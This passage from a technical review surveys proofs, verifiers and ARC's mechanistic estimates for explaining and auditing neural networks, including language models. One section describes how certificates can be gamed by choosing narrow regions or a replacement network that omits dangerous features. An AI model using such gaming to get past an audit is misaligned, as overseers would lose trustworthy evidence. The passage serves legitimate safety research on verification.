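where *D*(*x*) is a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The checker can multiply out *W*₂*D*(*x*)*W*₁ for one pattern of neurons, but a different input may produce a different pattern and so a different product. A layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² conceivable patterns. Only a tiny fraction of them ever occur, but the obvious way to find out which is to run the network on the inputs. Gross accepted that multiplying out then becomes equivalent to running every forward pass, meaning one complete calculation of the network's output for each input.

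A proof can avoid this by carrying a single error bound from layer to layer, as the crosscoder proof does. *Interactions between crosscoder features* writes the rule as

ε_*l* ≤ *K*_*l* ε_(*l*−1) + δ_*l*.

Here ε_*l* is the error bound after layer *l*, *K*_*l* is the most that the layer can stretch an error, and δ_*l* is the new error it adds. As a made-up example, suppose every layer can triple an error and adds a new error of 0.01. After ten layers the bound is 0.01 × (3¹⁰ − 1)/2, or about 295, although the new errors add up to only 0.1. The real error is probably far smaller, because an error would have to point in the most sensitive direction at every layer to grow that much, and the rule contains no information about direction.

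Some of the looseness in the crosscoder proof arises because the crosscoder misses most of what the last layer's MLP contributes, which better accounting for noise can't fix. The researchers measured how much of the performance lost by switching off a layer's MLP is recovered when the crosscoder's reconstruction stands in for it. The reconstruction recovers more than 90% on average in the first layer but 13% in the last.

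### Formulas for the cost of checking

A brute-force check runs one forward pass for every possible sequence, so each added token multiplies the number of passes by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 sequences of one token, 2.5 billion of two and 125 trillion of three. The computation for the cubic proof for the maximum networks grows as *v*³*k*², where *v* is the size of the vocabulary and *k* is the number of tokens, so a longer input adds only a modest amount of work.

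For a fixed body of text, brute force takes about *T* × *P* operations, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *P* is the number of weights in the model, because a forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. Gross told Filan that the ideal is a proof that takes about *T* + *P* operations to check, since the checker then reads the text once and the weights once. For a model with a billion weights and a text of ten billion tokens, the product is 10¹⁹ and the sum is about 10¹⁰, so checking the ideal proof would take nearly a billion times less computation. Gross said that the integral explanation of modular addition roughly reaches this ideal for the part of the network that it covers.

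Most of the computation in existing proofs goes into bounding the error terms. In the permutation experiment, calculating the idealised network's margin takes very little computation, while bounding the real network's distance from it takes as much as several forward passes. Gross said that "essentially all" of the proof consists of bounding this distance.

The crosscoder proof he proposed also has two parts. In the first, the checker takes a list of the features active at each token, which the prover supplies, and calculates what the model would predict if those features were a perfect description of it. This requires only the last step of the model, at a cost of about *d* × *v* per token. In the second, the checker bounds how much each pair of features could interfere with each other anywhere in the model, at a cost of about one forward pass per pair. With *n* features, the total is roughly

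*T* × *d* × *v* + *n*² × *P*.

The large term *T* × *P* disappears because the checker passes features through the model instead of tokens. Whether this saves computation depends on the number of features and the length of the text. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion weights, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000, and its crosscoder has a million features. The second term is then 10²³. Brute force also comes to 10²³ for a text of one trillion tokens, so the proof saves nothing at that length. For ten trillion tokens, brute force would take nearly ten times as much computation as the proof. With ten million features, the second term rises to 10²⁵, and the proof would take about ten times as much computation as brute force on the same ten trillion tokens.

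During the interview, Gross and Filan tried to work out which of the two terms is larger, but left it as an exercise for listeners. Gross conceded that the crosscoder might save no computation over brute force, which he said would be "slightly embarrassing".

Comparing features in pairs is a compromise between using less compute and getting a tighter bound. A proof that took each feature on its own and treated all the others as error would need less compute. But if 100 features were active at once, each would have 99 others counted against it, and the proof couldn't use the fact that one feature is the strongest. A pairwise proof can use that fact. Groups of three would allow tighter bounds but require *n*³ forward passes, so Gross suggested using them only where measurements show that three features interact.

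Even with pairs, he expected the bounds to be vacuous unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. If that is right, the proposal can't beat brute force in its present form, because setting *n* equal to *T* makes the second term *T*² × *P*, which is *T* times as much computation as brute force. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports vacuous whole-model bounds, which is consistent with the pessimistic half of his prediction. The researchers expect other ways of dividing the computation among features to reduce the error.

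The formula leaves out the computation needed to find the proof. To list the active features, the prover has to run the model on the whole text and record its internal values, so finding the proof already includes a full brute-force check. Only whoever checks the proof afterwards saves computation. Gross mentioned that the prover could use a sample of the text instead, which would make the result probabilistic.

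A model's design also affects the baseline. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights on each token. Gross put its full size at 600 to 700 billion weights but expected the cost of a proof to be closer to that of a model with 40 billion weights.

### What computational hardness implies

These costs describe particular methods, and a cleverer method might be cheaper. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, limits how far this can go. A network with ReLU steps can represent logical formulas. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

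1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The expression 1 − *a* stands for "not *a*", and another ReLU step can test whether all the clauses in a long list are true. A fairly small network can therefore output 1 on exactly those inputs that make a given formula true. Anyone who could quickly decide whether such a network ever outputs 1 could also quickly decide whether any formula of this type has a solution.

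The formula problem is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) found that many versions of the search for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, are also intractable.

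The length of a compact proof doesn't include the search for it, so a difficult search would not by itself make checking slow. But a safety guarantee is usually a claim that no bad input exists, and most complexity theorists believe that claims of this kind don't have short proofs in general. A person can prove the opposite claim by producing a bad input, which the checker can confirm by running the network once.

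"In general" refers to all the networks that someone could construct, including ones designed to be as hard to verify as possible. A network trained on an ordinary task may be easier to verify. Yip and colleagues, for example, could bound the error of 512 ReLU neurons with little computation because the neurons follow a regular pattern. Gross told Filan that he had not yet found any fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. But training doesn't ensure that a network will be easy to verify. A model that had learned to solve logical puzzles might contain something close to the network described above, and a guarantee about its answers to every puzzle could be just as hard to prove.

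Structureless noise causes difficulty even in problems much easier than NP-complete ones. The exact calculation is easy for the maximum networks, and Gross and colleagues were trying to reduce work that grows as *v*²*d* to work that grows as *vd*, but they lack good general tools even for this. The best method they know for bounding any matrix's largest singular value in less time than a full decomposition takes is the Frobenius norm, which produced the figure of 2,732.

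### Changing the network or weakening the guarantee

If the noise is harmless but hard to bound, a developer could remove it. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects on fine-tuning networks to suppress noise until proofs become possible. This should do little harm to performance in the maximum networks, since his impression is that they perform better without the remainder. In a larger network, much of what looks like noise when analyzing one mechanism is useful to another, and training can't push those values to zero without damaging the other mechanism. The guarantee would also apply only to the modified network, so the developer would have to deploy that one.

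*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives figures for a related trade-off. It penalizes all but the strongest feature at each neuron, which changes the crosscoder but not the language model. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the crosscoder's performance without the penalty and 63% with a moderate one. A penalty five times stronger made the second-strongest feature almost irrelevant, but the full reconstruction then recovered only half as much of the model's performance in that layer as it did with no penalty. Beyond a certain point, a stronger penalty makes the explanation easier to bound because the explanation describes less of what the model does.

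Gross's second idea applies to noise that the network needs. Large models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap slightly. The overlaps stay small because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. The direct way to confirm this for a given set of directions is to compare every pair, and Gross said that finding a much faster method for arbitrary directions would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

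Gross suggested arranging the directions by a rule. In four dimensions, for example, one set of directions could be the axes, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and a second set could be (½, ½, ½, ½) and three similar directions with two of the signs reversed. Directions in the same set are perpendicular, and the overlap between any direction in one set and any in the other is ½ in size. In 1,024 dimensions, the same construction gives an overlap of 1/32. The checker then needs to confirm only that each direction follows the rule, which takes one pass through the list, because a theorem gives the overlaps for all the pairs. However, someone would have to rearrange a trained network, or train a new one, so that its features follow such a rule and it still performs well. Gross said he imagines this would be needed and did not report having done it.

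The third remedy leaves the network unchanged and accepts a weaker guarantee. Filan proposed calculating randomly chosen entries in the product of the leftover matrices and inferring from them that the rest are small. For the vocabulary of 50,000 and width of 1,024 used above, calculating 1,000 entries would take about a thousandth of the work of calculating the whole table. Because the checker chooses the entries at random, the inference is valid even if the weights are not random. However, it limits only the number of large entries, not their size. If all 1,000 sampled entries are small, the checker can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the table is large, which could still be about 7.5 million of its 2.5 billion entries.

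Gross thought this was a very good approach and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with him. He hadn't worked out the details. Some matrices belong to several paths through a network, so the checker would need to decide whether to reuse the same samples for each path and how to combine the results. He saw the idea as close to ARC's mechanistic estimates, and he preferred to prove what he could about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or default assumptions for the rest.

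Gross said he didn't expect anyone to get compact proofs about models like GPT-4 as developers now deploy them. At most, he thought, a proof might involve running the model on nearly every input and skipping a few near-duplicates, such as a sentence that differs from another only in a capital letter. He was more hopeful about uses with stakes high enough that a developer would accept large costs and change the model to suit the proof.

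## Tests of automated verifiers on circuits and language models

The accuracy proofs for toy transformers depend on arguments that people wrote by hand for each network design. A neural-network verifier is a program that needs no such argument. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the program tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. Most work on verifiers concerns image classifiers, where the usual condition is that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer. Developers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, most recently in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Three studies from 2026 apply verifiers or similar solvers to explanations of how networks work. Some of the models in these studies are far larger than the toy transformers, up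 to a language model with more than a billion weights, but the theorems cover much less than the accuracy proofs do.

### How a verifier works

The set of inputs is usually infinite. It might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.01 at every pixel, so the verifier can't try them one by one. Instead, it encloses the set in a simple geometric shape and calculates a second shape that is sure to contain everything the first layer could produce. It then does the same for each later layer. If the last shape lies entirely within the permitted outputs, the condition holds for the whole set. If part of the shape lies outside, the verifier can't determine whether the condition holds, because every shape also contains points that the network can't produce.

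An example with two neurons shows why the shapes grow. Let *x* be any number from −1 to 1, and let *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(−*x*). Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges gives an upper bound of 2 for *a* + *b*, but the true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never active together.

More careful verifiers record how each value depends on the input. CORA, a verification toolbox, uses shapes called zonotopes and replaces the bent graph of ReLU with a straight, sloping band around it. In this example, a suitable pair of bands is

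*a* = *x*/2 + ¼ ± ¼ and *b* = −*x*/2 + ¼ ± ¼.

When the verifier adds the two bands, the *x* terms cancel and leave ½ ± ½, which is the correct range of 0 to 1. Subtracting them should give exactly *x*, but the verifier gets *x* ± ½, a range from −1.5 to 1.5. The real errors of the two bands are identical and cancel, but the verifier has recorded only their maximum sizes, so it adds those. If the next layer repeats the calculation, it starts with this wider range, and its own margins widen in proportion. After ten such layers, the computed range is about −58 to 58, although the true value always stays between −1 and 1.

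A verifier can regain precision by splitting the set. When *x* is positive, *a* is exactly *x* and *b* is exactly 0, and when *x* is negative, the roles are reversed, so running the verifier separately on each case gives the right answer. But each additional neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases. Exact verification is NP-complete, so verifiers run with a time limit. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

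### Circuits certified near a few images

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used alpha-beta-CROWN to search for circuits in four small image networks. They regard this verifier, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, as the leading one. They started from the whole network and tried to remove its parts one at a time. The parts were neurons in the network for handwritten digits and, in the other three, filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across the whole image.

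To test a removal, the team sets the part's output to zero and joins the reduced network to a copy of the full one, so that both receive the same image. The verifier then tries to prove that

|*f*_C(*z*) − *f*_G(*z*)| ≤ δ for every image *z* within ε of one of three sample images.

Here *f*_C is the reduced network's score for the correct answer, *f*_G is the full network's score, and δ is a tolerance. The part stays out only if the proof succeeds. For comparison, the team ran the same search with an ordinary test that compares the two scores only on the three sample images. The table gives averages over at least 100 groups of three images per network.

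| Task | Parts in network | Region ε | Circuit size, ordinary test | Circuit size, certified | Time, ordinary test | Time, certified | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s | 19% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28% |
| Small photographs | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 47% |
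| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 10% |

The certified circuits hold in 100% of cases because the search rejects any removal that the verifier can't prove safe. The last column shows that most circuits that pass the ordinary test fail somewhere very close to the images they passed on. Adding between one and three parts on average is enough to fix this. Certifying a circuit takes about 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as the ordinary test, and the certified circuits for 300 small photographs took more than 80 hours in total. The networks are also small, and the traffic-sign network has about 270,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes.

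To get these certificates, Hadad and colleagues had to settle for a small region. Changes of 0.015 are almost invisible in a photograph. For the digit network, they also tried a region five times as wide, with ε = 0.05. None of the circuits from the ordinary test held there, and the certified circuits kept an average of 28.75 neurons. The paper gives the network's size as 31 neurons in one place and 34 in another. By either count, the average certified circuit contains most of the network, so it explains little about how the network works. The wider region may require that many neurons, but some may also have stayed in because the verifier's enclosures were too loose or because it reached its limit of 45 seconds per question.

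The condition on the outputs matters as much as the region. The tolerance for digits is 2 points and applies only to the correct digit's score, so the circuit could score another digit higher and still pass. The certified circuit grew from 16 neurons to 28 when the team instead required all ten scores to stay within 4 points of the full network's, and it shrank to 12 when they required only that the winning digit keep half of its lead over the runner-up.

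Ablation tests are weak because they try only a few replacements for the removed parts, such as zeros or averages. In a second set of experiments, Hadad and colleagues had the verifier consider every combination of values that the removed parts could take for inputs near the sample image, a local version of the worst-case ablation in the accuracy proofs. Depending on the network, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this check. These percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of the circuits for the photograph network.

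In a further experiment that imposed both guarantees at once, one search ended with an empty circuit because the tolerance was wide enough for a network with every part removed to pass. The team excluded this result, although the theorem was true.

Even a certificate for a wide region would show only that the circuit's outputs match the network's, not that the circuit is the mechanism the network uses. In practice, researchers have little besides the network's outputs to compare a circuit with. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

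### Exact checks of small circuits and stand-ins

Somani, an independent researcher, avoids enclosures that grow by translating a circuit into exact formulas and giving them to a general-purpose solver. The explanation is a short program, and the solver searches for an input on which the program and the circuit make different choices. If it proves that no such input exists, the explanation is correct for the whole stated set of inputs.

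The first experiments use a transformer with about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Its two tasks are choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark and choosing between two kinds of closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. The solver confirmed that the circuits match their programs, that irrelevant differences in the input don't change their choice, and that every connection in them matters for at least one input. With so few inputs, running each circuit on all of them would show equally well that it matches its program.

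The fourth property does need a proof, because it concerns infinitely many cases. It says that the model's choice stays the same under any change of up to ε in each of the numbers that enter its last step. In a version of the model without normalisation, that step is linear, so the calculation is short. If **u**_y and **u**_t are the weight vectors for the right and the wrong token, such a change can reduce the right token's lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the vectors' entries. The property holds exactly when the lead is larger than that. The effect of the change doesn't grow from layer to layer, because the change enters after all the nonlinear steps. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover changes to the model's input text.

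The method was fragile. When Somani retrained the small model with the same design, the solver could no longer settle the fourth property for either task. Half of the inputs lay close to a point where the model's normalisation step switches between formulas, and the proof method didn't work across the switch. The method found no wrong choice, even when Somani reduced ε to a tenth of its original size. Removing normalisation solved the problem, so the obstacle was the network's design rather than its behaviour.

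For circuits that are too hard to translate, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit, and the solver compares the explanation with the imitation. The solver certified a program for closing brackets, which matched the imitation everywhere in a bounded set of abstract inputs. It refuted a program for quotation marks by finding a three-token input on which the program and the circuit disagree. That program had agreed with the circuit on every example in the data set, so an ordinary test on those examples would have passed a false explanation. The certificate for brackets applies to the original circuit only if the imitation matches the circuit on every input in the set, which someone has to establish separately.

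Somani had to change a network the size of GPT-2 in order to check it. Somani first looked for circuits in a version without normalisation. The best small circuit for quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, and the bracket circuit was right on all 512 only when it kept all 144 attention heads. Somani therefore replaced an attention head with a short symbolic program, adjusted only the weights that carry the program's output, and obtained a circuit with three connections. The solver-based check of all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier, more direct translation had needed about 494 seconds to build the formulas for a single prompt.

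This certificate applies to a model that Somani built, on a fixed list of prompts, for a choice between two tokens. The model also has another way to make this choice. It still picks the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the two heads that Somani originally selected are switched off, so the full model hardly needs the program that replaced the attention head. It does depend on the selected circuit as a whole, since it is right on only 710 prompts, little better than guessing, when the entire circuit is switched off. Somani reports this and does not claim that the original GPT-2-sized network works in the same way as the program.

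### Replacement networks, one layer at a time

Much current interpretability work on language models reads features from a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, that imitates an MLP layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked whether these features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and how far a verifier can bound the difference between the replacement network and the original.

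The tests covered nine published families of replacement networks for five models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. The mildest rewording replaced one word with a dictionary synonym. For the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence. The tests compared the 20 most active features on a chosen word before and after the rewording, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33.

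| Replacement network | Overlap, one synonym | Overlap, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
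| Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These are averages over layers. An overlap of 0.79 means about 18 of the 20 features remain, and an overlap of 0.13 means about five do. The drops of 73% and 95% emphasised in the paper's text match only the worst layer of the worst case, GPT-2's sparse autoencoder.

The figures also overstate the effect of rewording alone. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's internal numbers for every reworded version and drew the smallest box that contains them. They then searched the box for the point that displaces the most features. A box in hundreds of dimensions contains many combinations of values that none of the rewordings produced, and that perhaps no sentence could produce. In their leading example, about culturing a laboratory sample, the only rewording they give replaces "someone" with "somebody". The biology features disappear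 at a point the search found inside the box, but the paper does not show that this rewording removes them.

If the model itself processes the reworded sentence differently, a faithful replacement network should show different features, so a change in features is not necessarily a fault in the replacement network. Ladner and Althoff make this point and report that 21% of the one-synonym changes alter GPT-2's prediction of the next word.

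Ladner and Althoff therefore measured faithfulness directly. A replacement network passes at level δ if every output number stays within δ of the correct one at every point in the box. CORA gives a certified upper bound on the largest difference, and a search for bad points gives a lower bound. For the sparse autoencoder, the upper bound is small in GPT-2's first layers (below 1 in layer 1) and rises in later layers. The lower bound rises too, so loose enclosures can't fully explain the increase. They conclude that the features in later layers are arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

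The enclosures become looser as the box grows. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median certified value is about four times the value found by the search for one-synonym changes, and about ten times for full rephrasings. That autoencoder has 131,072 features and uses only the 32 strongest at a time. With the largest boxes, the verifier can't determine for 131,037 of them whether they could be among the 32.

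Training can make a replacement network easier to certify. Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer 6 autoencoder of GPT-2 and penalised the size of the verifier's enclosure as well as ordinary reconstruction error. The certified gap fell by about 90%, and the number of features active on an ordinary input fell from 74 to 14. The gap is still large. In a run with the default settings, it has a median of about 50 and exceeds 870 for a quarter of the sentences. In the median case, the boxes extend only 0.69 from their centre in their widest direction.

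Retraining also worsens the bound for small boxes, which the 90% figure doesn't show. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes that extend 0.01 in every direction, the median certified gap was 11 for the original autoencoder and 30 for the retrained one. The retrained network is less accurate on ordinary inputs, but its output changes less when the input moves, so its bound is better only for larger boxes. With boxes that extend 0.5 in every direction, both bounds are too large to be useful, at about 51,000 for the original and 18,000 for the retrained network. The boxes around reworded sentences gave much better bounds, presumably because they are wide in only a few of the 768 directions.

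The certificates also guarantee little about the features that an auditor would read. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could overtake it anywhere in the box. After retraining, only two or three of the original 20 meet this condition, so the guaranteed overlap is 2/38 to 3/37, or about 0.05 to 0.08. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own fragility. That is plausible given the 21% figure, but loose enclosures could also contribute, since the guaranteed overlap is only a lower bound.

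The method could produce certificates only by verifying each layer separately, instead of following inputs through the whole model. Each layer has its own theorem, which assumes that the layer's input lies in a box drawn around activations observed on sample sentences. Joining the theorems would require a proof that every output a layer can produce from inputs in its box lies inside the next layer's box. In GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes are still about five times too small for this. Verification takes a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop with a graphics processor, so 200 sentences and 12 layers take roughly 56 hours.

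In these tests, the mathematics and arithmetic are in some ways more secure than in the hand-written accuracy proofs. Ladner and Althoff used the proof assistant Lean to check the steps they added to the verifier's method, and Somani's solver uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

### Narrowing the theorem

A developer can make a check feasible by giving up proof or by proving a weaker claim. All three studies took the second approach. Their certificates are valid, but a phrase such as "formally verified" obscures how much weaker the claims became.

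| Work | Network | What the theorem is about | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy proofs for maximum-finding transformers | Fewer than 10,000 weights | How often the whole network is right | Every possible input, up to about 10³⁶ |
| Hadad and colleagues | Up to about 270,000 weights for the traffic-sign network | Whether a circuit's score stays near the full network's | Small regions around three images at a time |
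| Somani, direct check | About 8,000 weights | Whether a circuit's choice between two tokens matches a program | 128 inputs per task |
| Somani, GPT-2 scale | A rebuilt model of GPT-2's size | The same, for a circuit built for the purpose | 1,280 listed prompts |
| Ladner and Althoff | 124 million weights for GPT-2, with further tests on models of up to 2.6 billion | How closely a replacement network imitates one layer | Boxes around one word's activations in each of 200 sentences |

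Unlike the accuracy proofs, which compare the network with the right answer, certificates for circuits and replacement networks compare an explanation with the network. A faithful circuit would therefore pass even if the network gave dangerous answers. Whoever applies for the certificate also chooses the region, tolerance and object. If an overseer required a certified circuit for the digit network without specifying the region, a developer could choose ε = 0.005 and present 14.5 neurons as the explanation, although the certified circuit needs almost twice as many at ε = 0.05.

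A formal check can be easy to game if the property it verifies is poorly chosen. Ladner and Althoff describe a replacement network in which the same harmless features are active for every input. A verifier would correctly certify that rewording an input never changes the features, but an auditor would learn nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff guard against this by also bounding the difference between the replacement network and the model. They note that the replacement network may still lack a feature for some dangerous concept, and that bounds on its other features would not reveal the omission.

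Somani, like Ladner and Althoff, got the best results by changing a network to suit the checker. Gross expects high-stakes uses to require the same. Extending the input regions is harder. An accuracy proof for the maximum-finding networks groups inputs by what the network does with them, so one check covers a whole group, but a verifier has to start again for every region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, covering every possible 28-by-28 image would take 50⁷⁸⁴ boxes of the size that Hadad and colleagues used. Only a tiny share of those boxes contain anything that looks like a digit, but nobody has a definition exact enough to identify them.

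## Mechanistic estimates measured against random sampling

The verifier studies still required proofs but narrowed what their theorems cover. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead keeps broad questions, such as how often a model gives a catastrophic answer across all its inputs, and accepts mechanistic estimates, calculated from the model's weights, in place of proofs. Because these estimates are unproven, ARC judges them by whether they get at least as close to the truth as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

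### Assuming independence until someone finds structure

ARC doubts that proofs will scale to large networks because a proof must allow for the worst-case error from every interaction between a network's parts, even interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Showing that these interactions are harmless would require proving an absence of structure, which mathematicians often cannot do even in simple cases. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although no known pattern favours any digit.

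The usual informal argument about π treats its digits as random and concludes that each digit appears one tenth of the time. ARC wants to reason about neural networks in the same way. It starts from the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. A heuristic explanation is an argument built on this presumption, and its conclusion may be revised if someone later finds structure that the argument left out.

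A small circuit shows how the default works. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be random bits, each true half the time, and let the circuit compute

(*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃).

Each bracket is true 1/4 of the time, so if the brackets were independent, the circuit would output "true" 1/16 of the time. The correct figure is 1/8, because all three bits have to be true. The estimate is too low because *x*₂ appears in both brackets, so they aren't independent, and anyone who notices this can correct it. A proof that used only the two probabilities of 1/4 would never be wrong, but it could show only that the correct figure is between 0 and 1/4.

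Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the maximum-finding transformer from the compact-proofs experiment. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

### Counting surprise in bits

A lucky guess can also be close to the truth, so ARC has a second measure, surprise accounting, which counts how much of a behaviour still looks like coincidence. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation counts the facts that had to be checked and could have turned out otherwise, then adds the surprise that remains once those facts are known.

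ARC works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

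With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. Knowing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit slightly opposed to each other, but it takes 15 bits to state and hardly changes the total. Adding the pattern of AND and OR gates shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE.

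In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC does not require a proof. ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, which for a trained network is the number of bits of optimisation that training applied. An explanation counts as a full understanding if its total surprise is no higher than that number. If a network has memorised a list of facts and no explanation has a lower total than the list, the list is good enough.

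### The matching sampling principle

ARC now focuses on the comparison with sampling, which is easier to measure and which it generally considers the easier target. Sampling is still hard to beat, because the expected squared error of an average over *N* random runs is the variance of a single run divided by *N*, however complicated the network is.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do as well, under the name "matching sampling principle". Let *M*_θ be a network with weights θ that takes two strings of bits, a context *c* and a further input *x*, and returns a number. For every network design there is an estimator *G*, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights, such that for every tolerance ε:

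- *G* takes at most a constant factor more time than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].
- *G* is mechanistic.

E is the average over random values and Var is the variance. The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs, so the estimator must be at least as accurate as this sampling, on average over contexts.

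The explanation π is advice to the estimator about how this particular network works. ARC expects it to be a formal object that may be as large as the network and as unreadable to people. The context *c* prevents a trivial solution. If the estimator had to answer only one question about the network, the advice could just be the answer. A random context allows far too many possible questions for that, so the advice has to describe structure that helps with many of them.

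"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC illustrates it with an estimator whose advice suggests that a network's average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ for inputs of *n* bits, because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs behave like the 100. The brute-force baseline for proofs also counts only the inputs actually run, but it assumes the worst case for the rest, while a mechanistic estimator uses its default estimate, here 0.

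ARC supports the principle with an intuition about coincidences. Suppose the default argument predicts that a circuit outputs "true" half the time, but the real figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something must cause it, and advice can describe the cause. Several gates might share an input, as in the three-bit circuit. Or the output might depend on only ten of the input bits and happen to be "true" for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, in which case the estimator can run all 1,024.

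The gain over sampling should be largest for rare events. ARC imagines a detector that labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once. If each holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure that probability directly, but only about three million in total to estimate how often each condition holds separately.

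The principle is only that good advice exists. A stronger version, which ARC calls "train and explain", adds that an explaining algorithm can build the advice while the network trains, using about as much computation as training does. Training would then take twice the computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

### Propagating cumulants through a network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested an estimator of this kind, cumulant propagation, on MLPs. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The estimator passes a summary of all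 the inputs from layer to layer:

1. The inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, so they start with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix *W* turns the means μ into *W*μ and the covariances Σ into *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At the nonlinear step (ReLU in most of the experiments), the estimator treats the numbers coming in as if they followed a bell curve with those means and covariances. A formula then gives the mean and variance of each neuron's output. The covariance between two neurons shrinks by a factor equal to the product of the shares of inputs on which each is active.
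4. The estimator repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer and reports the mean at the output.

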